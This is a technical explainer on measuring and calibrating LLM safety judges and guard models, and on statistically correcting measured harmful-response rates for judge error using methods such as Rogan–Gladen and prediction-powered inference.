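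The confidence scores that models state are too coarse for some uses. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which leaves few places to set a threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that the model QwQ-32B flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. It caught 30.6% of harmful texts when they used the probability it assigned to its verdict word, but 10.0% when they used its stated confidence. With stated confidence, it caught none on five of the nine datasets.

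### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

A judge can rank texts perfectly and still give inaccurate probabilities. Suppose it gives every harmful text a 99% probability of harm and every harmless text 90%. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 95% would sort every text correctly. But at the usual threshold of 50% it flags everything, and the 90% is far too high because none of the texts that received it is harmful.

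A judge can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which responses fulfil a request. In *SORRY-Bench*, people labelled 30.4% of responses as fulfilling the request. A judge that gave every response the same 30.4% probability would have no calibration error, but its scores wouldn't separate those responses from the rest.

A reliability diagram shows calibration as a graph. The evaluator groups verdicts by confidence, then plots each group's average confidence against the share of its verdicts that are right. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident judge's points fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

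ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 0.95 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.65, of which 60 are right:

ECE = ½ × |0.80 − 0.95| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.10

The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping the verdicts, is the average squared difference between the probability of harm and the outcome (1 for a harmful text, 0 for a harmless one). For these 200 verdicts it is 0.2125. If the judge had stated the correct confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, it would have been 0.20, so only 0.0125 of the score comes from poor calibration. The remaining 0.20 reflects how often the judge is unsure or wrong. A lower Brier score can therefore mean better calibration, better ranking or both.

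A low ECE can hide large errors on borderline cases. For example, a judge might have 98% confidence and 98% accuracy on 900 clear cases, but 90% confidence and 55% accuracy on 100 borderline cases. Its ECE would be only 0.035, although its confidence is 35 percentage points too high on the cases where an evaluator would want to rely on it. The same judge would have an even lower ECE on a benchmark with a smaller share of borderline cases.

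An average can also hide which kind of mistake a judge makes. The model with the lowest ECE of the five that Hu ranked, OLMo 2 7B, missed 54% of harmful texts. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged 85% of the harmless texts. (Even a well-calibrated judge would show some error in a split like this, since every flag on a harmless text is wrong by definition. A gap as large as Llama's is still a warning.)

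### The first guard models

In a 2024 study that appeared at ICLR 2025, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The models included three versions of Llama Guard, two Aegis models and WildGuard. All nine classified responses, and six also classified prompts. On prompts, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.144 for the best model, WildGuard, to 0.285 for the worst. On responses, it ranged from 0.114 for the best model, MD-Judge, to 0.280 for the worst.

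Most of the errors came from overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that general models are overconfident too.

Calibration was often worse on adversarial prompts. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on one such set, the best of the guards tested, but its ECE was 0.349. Most of that error must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence scores indicated. An F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence could add at most about 0.13 to the ECE. Scores that are too low send correct verdicts to reviewers unnecessarily.

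Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 on responses from Qwen and 0.373 on responses from Koala. Some of this difference may be noise, since small samples tend to inflate ECE.

A further test showed that a response's score can depend partly on the user's request. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' responses with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. The three Llama Guard models' average probability that the blank was safe was about 63% after a safe request, but only 16% to 29% after an unsafe one.

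### Newer guard models

Newer guards are not reliably better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Ranking ability here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking:

| Guard model | Ranking ability | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
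| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6 | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but had the highest ECE of these six. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on every measure. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct label, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes. A judge that gave 50% for every text would score 0.69. Llama Guard 4's 1.69 is far worse, which suggests it was almost certain about some of its wrong verdicts.

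Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two results. This requires the model to account for the whole text, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence. Lek and colleagues designed the model and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Training a guard to score paraphrases alike may also improve calibration, according to *Guarding the Meaning*.

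In Hu's comparison, four specialised guards had an average expected calibration error of about 0.13 on data unlike their training data, against 0.205 for the general models. Despite the guards' better calibration, ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful texts and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%, compared with an average of 18% for the general models. ShieldGemma missed so many partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

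### Judges that reason first

When a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the probability it assigns to the verdict word can become nearly useless as a measure of doubt. By then the judge has already argued for a label, so that label is almost certain to come next. Its probability reflects how clearly the argument leads to the verdict and is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

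Chegini and colleagues tracked how a model's confidence changed as it reasoned by stopping it at each word and reading off the probability of "unsafe". In one example, that probability rose from 9% to 99% for a safe text. They also trained a Llama 3 8B judge that could answer with or without reasoning. Reasoning made it more accurate overall, but when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless texts, the judge caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

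*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) later reported an even more extreme case, a reasoning guard for text and images that gave scores of practically zero or one 99.8% of the time. Moving the threshold between those extremes would barely make the filter stricter or more lenient. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an ECE of 0.043. The two guards use different underlying models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

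For reasoning models, agreement between runs may be a better measure of confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models on image questions unrelated to safety, found that reasoning usually made answer probabilities less well calibrated but made agreement better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. Measuring agreement may not help with every safety judge, though. When Na had the reasoning guard write its argument again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Its F1 on text responses was about 79%, so it must have repeated many of its mistakes.

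Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning is a promising alternative. Chegini and colleagues tried it on a related task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. On one dataset, at a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B caught 27% of these answers without reasoning, 71% with reasoning and 79% with the averaged scores. Telling a judge to flag a text only if it is at least 90% certain also helped reasoning models, but they still did worse than models that answered directly. These tests used fairly small open models, so the results may not hold for today's strongest judges.

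### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It uses the temperature formula from the section on repeated runs, but only to adjust the score after the judge has answered:

1. Collect texts with human labels and record the judge's logits for "safe" and "unsafe".
2. Divide the logits by a number T and recalculate the probabilities.
3. Try different values of T and keep the one with the lowest log loss.
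4. Check the result on labelled texts that played no part in choosing T.

Setting T above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5. In the example with an ECE of 0.10, a T of 2 lowers the 0.95 confidence to 0.81 and the 0.65 confidence to 0.58. The true accuracies are 0.80 and 0.60, so the ECE falls to about 0.02.

Temperature scaling never changes which label has the higher logit, so every verdict stays the same at a threshold of 0.5. It also preserves the ranking of texts by score. Hu fitted one temperature for each of the six general models, with values from 2.7 to 9.0, and cut their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of harmless texts after scaling.

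The gains are smaller when the labelled texts come from a different dataset. Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and used it on all the others. Average ECE on responses improved by at most 0.033 for eight of the nine guards and worsened for the ninth, MD-Judge.

They also tried two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration measures the judge's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. It slightly improved five of the six guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.144 to 0.241. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the judge's average score on a batch of real texts, and it made all six guards worse on prompts. The likely problem is that a batch may score high because most of its texts are harmful, and the method then corrects for a bias that isn't there.

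Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that labels from one task and unlabelled texts from another cannot guarantee calibration on the second task without further assumptions. They also tested 13 judges on eight tasks, including mathematics, summaries and code. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task made calibration worse in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a correction fitted on another task. The two corrections used different formulas, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, a few labels from the texts a judge will grade seem to be more useful than many from another task.

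### When harmful texts become rarer

Even a perfectly calibrated score becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. Suppose half the texts in a test are harmful, and so are half of those that score 0.5. If only 1% of texts are harmful in another setting, but harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same as before, there will be 99 harmless texts for every harmful one among those that score 0.5. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a 1% chance of harm.

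The general rule uses odds, which are p / (1 − p):

new odds of harm = old odds of harm × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

| Correct score at a 50% base rate | Chance of harm at a 1% base rate | Chance of harm at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

This matters because many safety tests, including Hu's, contain roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, while harmful messages are rare on most live services. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its score into a probability also assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

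To correct for a new base rate, the evaluator has to add a constant to the difference between the two logits. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5. If the base rate goes from 50% to 1%, for example, the evaluator subtracts ln(99), or about 4.6, from the logit for "unsafe". This works only if the evaluator has a good estimate of the new base rate, and the judge's own measured rate may not be one.

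The correction also assumes that benchmark texts and live messages otherwise look the same, which is rarely quite true. Harmless texts in a benchmark are often chosen to resemble harmful ones, whereas most live messages are about ordinary things such as recipes or spreadsheets. A score of 0.9 might therefore mean something rather different on live traffic even after the correction, and measuring the difference requires labelled live messages.

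### Choosing a threshold

With a calibrated score, the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Flagging a text with a probability of harm p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Passing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a text is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. But if the score was calibrated on balanced data and only 1% of the texts being judged are harmful, the threshold would need to be about 0.91 to get the same result. Using 0.09 would flag far too many harmless texts.

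The costs also affect which judge is best. Hu calculates the average cost per text, counting each false alarm as 1:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss

Applying this at a 5% base rate to two of the judges, and to a filter that never flags anything, gives:

| Judge | False positive rate | Miss rate | Average cost if a miss costs 1 | Average cost if a miss costs 10 |
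|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Hu reports that OLMo is the best judge when harmful texts are rare and missing one is as bad as blocking a harmless text, but using no filter would be better still. Qwen becomes the best choice when a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful block. Nobody can determine from the data how bad each mistake is, so whoever owns the policy has to judge how many blocked homework questions are as bad as one missed threat.

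Many filter owners find it easier to set a limit on false alarms, such as flagging at most 1% of harmless messages. This doesn't require calibrated scores. The evaluator scores a sample of harmless messages and sets the threshold so that only the top 1% score above it. The sample has to be large, since 1% of 200 messages is only two, and it should come from the traffic the filter will handle.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

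A judge can decide the cases it is confident about and leave the others to human reviewers. Calibration makes no difference to which cases are least certain, so what matters is ranking, and specifically whether wrong verdicts tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Hu measured this by removing the half of the verdicts with the lowest confidence. The last column follows from the other two:

| Judge | Error rate on all texts | Error rate on the confident half | Error rate on the uncertain half |
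|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 59.6% |

Referring low-confidence cases to a reviewer helps Qwen and Gemma a great deal. It helps OLMo much less, because OLMo gives many of its mistakes high confidence scores, so a reviewer would never see them. On the same test, errors by Na's guard for text and images fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Its confidence scores were lower for images, where it also made more mistakes.

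Human review improves the overall result only if people make fewer mistakes on the uncertain half than the judge would. For Gemma, their error rate would have to be below 26%. That may be difficult, because uncertain cases are often the ones people disagree on. *Trust or Escalate* by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), a study of judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers, found that on average 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the judges decided and 82% on cases they declined. For borderline texts, the underlying problem may be an unclear policy, which a reviewer would also have to interpret.

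A large service cannot review half of all texts, since even 1% of a million conversations would mean 10,000 reviews. An evaluator should therefore report the share of cases a judge decides alongside its error rate on them. *UniGuard* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated guard can appear strong by deciding only a few easy cases and sending the rest to more expensive reviewers.

### Judging with a guarantee

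Jung and colleagues developed a way to choose a confidence threshold that guarantees a minimum level of agreement with people. Suppose an evaluator wants a judge to disagree with people on at most 10% of the cases it decides, and accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. The evaluator collects about 500 human-labelled cases, starts from a very high threshold and lowers it step by step.

At each step, the evaluator counts disagreements among the cases above the threshold and calculates a plausible upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 cases, the observed rate is 6% and the 90% upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold can go lower. If a lower threshold gives 24 disagreements in 300 cases, the observed rate is 8% but the upper limit is about 10.4%, which is too high, so the evaluator stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

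The upper limit matters a lot. On a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials and decided 56% of cases. Trusting GPT-4's confidence directly, with a threshold of 0.9, met the target in only 42% of trials. Choosing a threshold from the observed rate, without the upper limit's margin for chance, met it in 47.5%.

The method works with almost any confidence score, but a better score lets the judge decide more cases. Jung and colleagues had the judge imitate several annotators, using examples of their past choices, and averaged the results. This cut GPT-4's ECE on one dataset from 0.217 to 0.095. Their system also starts with a cheap judge and passes uncertain cases to stronger ones.

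The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same source. When the researchers set the threshold on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, the guarantee still held in over 90% of trials. A new language, policy or base rate could be a much larger change than a switch of chatbots. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the majority of annotators, whose labels may be wrong.

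A guarantee about overall agreement is too weak for a safety filter, because a judge that flags nothing can meet it when harm is rare. The filter's owner needs separate guarantees for false alarms and misses, and establishing the one for misses requires harmful examples. To be 90% confident that a judge catches at least 95% of harmful conversations, an evaluator would need to see it catch all of them in a sample of 45. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, finding 45 harmful ones by random sampling would mean labelling about 45,000 conversations.

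## How can a measured rate be corrected for the judge's mistakes?

An evaluator who knows how often a judge misses harm and how often it raises false alarms can use simple algebra to estimate the true harmful rate from the measured one. The hard part is finding those two error rates, which come from a validation sample that people have labelled. The corrected rate can be badly wrong if that sample is small or differs from the responses the judge is grading.

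### The error equation

A judge's flags consist of the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Suppose a chatbot writes 8,000 responses, of which 700 are harmful, a true rate of 8.75%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 595 of the harmful responses and 365 of the 7,300 harmless ones. In total it flags 960 responses, a measured rate of 12%.

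The evaluator then rewords the grading prompt, and the judge becomes stricter. Its sensitivity rises to 0.92 and its specificity falls to 0.90. On the same responses it now raises 1,374 flags, a measured rate of 17.2%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. (Experiments with rewording have produced much larger swings than this.)

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

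true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

| | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Measured rate | 12.0% | 17.2% |
| Corrected rate | 8.75% | 8.75% |

This works only if the evaluator estimates the error rates again for the new prompt. Applying the old ones to the new verdicts would give 15.2%. The correction also applies only to the overall rate and does not identify which of the 960 flags are wrong.

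With the original prompt, misses and false alarms cancel out when the true rate is 25%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 25% and too low when it is above. Even a chatbot that never gave a harmful response would have a measured rate of about 5%, because the judge flags 5% of harmless responses.

This minimum gives a quick check on published error rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots with ordinary and adversarial prompts. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those figures held for the whole test, no measured rate could be much below 37.9%, but the reported rates were 11.08% for ordinary prompts and 18.65% for adversarial ones. The correction would give impossible rates of −59% and −42%. The responses that people labelled were probably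 harder to judge than the rest.

The error rates must also use the same unit that the benchmark counts. If the benchmark counts a request as harmful when at least one of many attempts is flagged, the evaluator needs error rates per request, not per response.

### How certain is the corrected rate?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Their paper, which first appeared in November 2025, is about correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra is the same for harmful and harmless ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

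[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the measured rate, n the number of graded responses, θ the corrected rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The validation sample contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful texts. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty from the graded responses, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction.

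With 200 harmless and 200 harmful validation texts, the corrected rate in the example is 8.75% ± 3.6 percentage points. About 92% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, 6% from the graded responses and 2% from the sensitivity estimate. Grading unlimited extra responses would narrow the interval only to ± 3.5 points.

The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend adjusts for small samples, for example by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each validation group. In the example it runs from 4.4% to 11.9%. They simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true rates, and their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

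Since specificity causes most of the uncertainty here, harmless texts deserve most of the labels. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing them that holds when the judge is fairly accurate:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − sp) / (1 − se)]

For the example, this gives a ratio of 4.2 harmless texts to each harmful one, or 324 harmless and 76 harmful out of 400. The interval shrinks from ±3.6 points to ±3.0. The rule requires rough error rates in advance, which they suggest getting from a pilot with about ten texts of each kind. A pilot this small gives only a very rough estimate for a good judge, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag none of ten harmless texts 60% of the time.

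In practice an evaluator doesn't know which texts are harmful until someone has labelled them. A random sample of 400 responses would contain about 35 harmful ones and would also give an interval of plus or minus 3.0 points. The rule is more useful for someone adding labels to an existing collection, such as one with far too few harmless texts.

The corrected estimate, which uses the judge's 8,000 verdicts, is slightly less precise than one that ignores the judge. If the evaluator reported only the share of those 400 random responses that people found harmful, the interval would be plus or minus 2.8 points.

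Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

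### Prediction-powered inference

Another method makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average on the unlabelled data and subtract its average error on the labelled data. For a harmful rate:

estimate = judge's rate on the test set − (judge's rate − human rate on the validation sample)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the 8,000 responses. In a random validation sample of 400 more responses, it flags 50 (12.5%) while people label 38 (9.5%) harmful, so its rate is three percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 12% − 3%, or 9%, and the evaluator doesn't need to calculate sensitivity or specificity to get it.

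The method is valid even with a poor judge, but the interval will be wide because the judge's errors vary a lot from text to text. A good judge can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms when they used a vision model, and 449 without it.

A later version, often called PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

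estimate = human rate on the validation sample + λ × (judge's rate on the test set − judge's rate on the validation sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased judge, and that with a suitable weight its variance is no higher than that of human labels alone.

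This table applies the standard large-sample formulas to the example, with 8,000 responses graded only by the judge and a separate random sample labelled by people. It shows the 95% margin in percentage points:

| Method | 100 human labels | 400 human labels | 1,600 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 | ±2.8 | ±1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.8 | ±3.0 | ±1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.8 | ±2.5 | ±1.4 |
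| PPI++ | ±4.0 | ±2.0 | ±1.1 |

PPI++ with 400 labels is about as precise as human labels alone with 750. That is a useful saving, but a smaller one than the 8,000 extra verdicts might suggest. (The margins for 100 labels are rough, since such a sample would contain only about nine harmful texts.)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same source. They also tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using human labels for a random tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor at this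 task, which hurts Rogan–Gladen most because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was as low as 0.14.

### When the validation sample is unlike the test set

The advantage can reverse when harmful texts are more common in the validation sample than in the test set. Suppose the evaluator validates the judge on an existing collection of 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts. The judge flags 85% of the harmful texts and 5% of the harmless ones, or 45% overall, while the human rate is 50%. Prediction-powered inference therefore adds five points to the measured 12%, giving 17%, about twice the true rate. PPI++, with the weight that would be best if the two sets matched, gives about 25%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 8.75%, because it uses only the judge's error rates within each group, which don't depend on the groups' sizes.

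Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a true rate of 50% in the test set and between 25% and 75% in the validation sample. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

Prediction-powered inference can be adapted to a changed base rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this to count plankton in images from 2014, using labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the particles. Like Rogan–Gladen, their adapted method assumes that the model's error rates within each class stay the same. Evaluators who deliberately label some kinds of response more often than others can correct for the uneven sampling by weighting the labels, if they record each response's chance of selection.

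Neither method works if the harmful or harmless texts in the validation set differ in kind from those being measured. For example, if someone chose the harmless validation texts because they resemble harmful ones, the judge's specificity on them might be 0.85 instead of 0.95. Rogan–Gladen would then turn the measured 12% into −4%. A negative rate is clearly wrong, but a specificity of 0.92 would give 5.2%, which looks plausible.

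*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) adds that if the reason a text lacks a label is connected to what the label would have been, every method the paper considers is biased, including using human labels alone. This could easily happen in safety work, for example if reviewers skip the most disturbing responses or an evaluator drops the ones reviewers can't agree on.

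They also warn against using the same labels to choose a grading prompt and to estimate its error rates. An evaluator who uses 400 human labels to pick the best of 12 prompts needs a new set of labels for the estimate.

### Rates close to zero

Suppose the true rate is only 0.5%, so that 40 of the 8,000 responses are harmful. The judge's measured rate is 5.4%, nearly all of it false alarms. If the evaluator estimates specificity from 200 harmless texts, the uncertainty in that estimate alone adds about plus or minus 4 percentage points to the corrected rate, eight times the true rate.

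The judge should wrongly flag about 10 of those 200 texts, but by chance it might easily flag 7 or 13. The corrected rate would then be 2.3% or −1.4%, respectively. Reducing this part of the uncertainty to a quarter of a percentage point would take about 45,000 human-labeled harmless texts. A judge with a lower false positive rate would help a great deal, but 200 texts are too few to show that the rate is low enough. Even if a judge flagged none of them, its false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%.

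Reviewers could get a far more useful answer than the correction gives by checking every flag and a random sample of the responses that the judge passed. They would find 34 truly harmful responses among the judge's 432 flags, so at least 0.43% of the 8,000 responses are harmful. If they then labeled 400 of the passed responses and found nothing harmful, the number of misses would probably be no more than 70, and the true rate would lie between about 0.4% and 1.3%. This would take 832 labels in total.

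The correction fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured rate is zero, Rogan–Gladen can only return zero or a negative number. The study concludes that if a judge misses most defects, a measured rate near zero is almost no evidence of how many there are.

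### Labelling only what the judge flags

Many evaluators ask people to check only the flagged responses, which takes little work and shows the judge's precision. In the running example, 595 of the 960 flags are correct, a precision of 62%. Multiplying the measured rate by precision gives 7.4%, the share of all responses that are harmful and were caught by the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts attack success rates this way, and in one comparison the attack that had looked most effective turned out to be the least effective.

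The adjustment removes false alarms but can't account for harmful responses that the judge passed. If the judge passed 105 harmful responses, its sensitivity is 85% and the true rate is 8.75%. If it passed 595, its sensitivity is 50% and the true rate is 14.9%. The judge flags the same 960 responses either way, so telling the two cases apart requires labels on passed responses.

Few of the responses the judge passes are harmful, so the estimate of its sensitivity improves slowly as people label more of them. If people labelled 300 of the 7,040 passed responses and found four harmful ones, the judge's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 96%.

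The true rate is easier to pin down than sensitivity, since the evaluator can add up the harm in the two groups directly:

true rate = share flagged × share of flagged responses that are harmful + share passed × share of passed responses that are harmful

In the example, the corrected rate is 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.015, or 8.75%. With 200 labels from each group, the margin is about plus or minus 1.7 points, slightly narrower than PPI++ achieves with 400 randomly chosen labels. Both samples have to come from the test set itself, because the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate.

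### Error rates borrowed from another chatbot

Labelling a new validation sample for every chatbot is expensive, so evaluators may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them. If the error rates really are the same for two chatbots, comparing them is simple. The false-alarm term cancels, leaving:

difference in true rates = difference in measured rates / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

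With the original judge, which has a denominator of 0.80, a measured difference of four points means a true difference of five.

A judge's error rates often differ between the systems it grades. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of two systems that both have a true harmful rate of 50%. The judge is right on 80% of each system's responses, but the measured harmful rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.76 and 0.84 on the first system and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. They also mention a real case, in which two kinds of judge often mistook the older model Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

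Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, published in May, works out what happens to the Rogan–Gladen correction when the evaluator applies chatbot A's error rates to chatbot B. With large samples, B's corrected rate is wrong by:

[B's true rate × (se_B − se_A) − (1 − B's true rate) × (sp_B − sp_A)] / (se_A + sp_A − 1)

Suppose A and B both have a true rate of 8.75%, but B's refusals are long and describe the danger in detail, so the judge's specificity is 0.92 on B and 0.95 on A. B's measured rate is 14.7%. Correcting it with A's error rates gives 12.2%, so B appears 3.4 points more harmful than A. With 8,000 responses from each, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about two to five points, so the difference would look statistically significant even though the true rates are equal. B would still appear more harmful if its true rate were one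 point lower than A's.

The interval is narrow because A's specificity and its uncertainty cancel out of the comparison. The calculation assumes that B's specificity is the same as A's. The error also grows as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Fiedler proposes using J to check whether a judge is good enough to correct, and the difference in J between two models, ΔJ, to check whether they can share error rates. If the confidence interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the models shouldn't share error rates, but an interval that includes zero doesn't establish that they can.

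Fiedler tested this on exam questions, not safety. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered them, and a judge decided whether each answer's reasoning led to the correct choice. The answer key provided the true labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge:

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
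| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In mathematics the two models were practically tied. The uncorrected verdicts put Qwen clearly ahead, and correcting both models with the judge's error rates for Qwen nearly doubled this false lead. The interval for ΔJ, −0.25 to 0.02, just included zero, so the diagnostic would not have ruled out using the same error rates for both models.

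Biology was worse, but the diagnostic worked there. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and the interval for ΔJ was well away from zero. Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though it overstated the lead by ten points and its interval missed the true value. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, while the separate Rogan–Gladen estimates used twice as many.

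Correcting with borrowed error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. In Fiedler's simulations of a weak judge, this happened when the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other.

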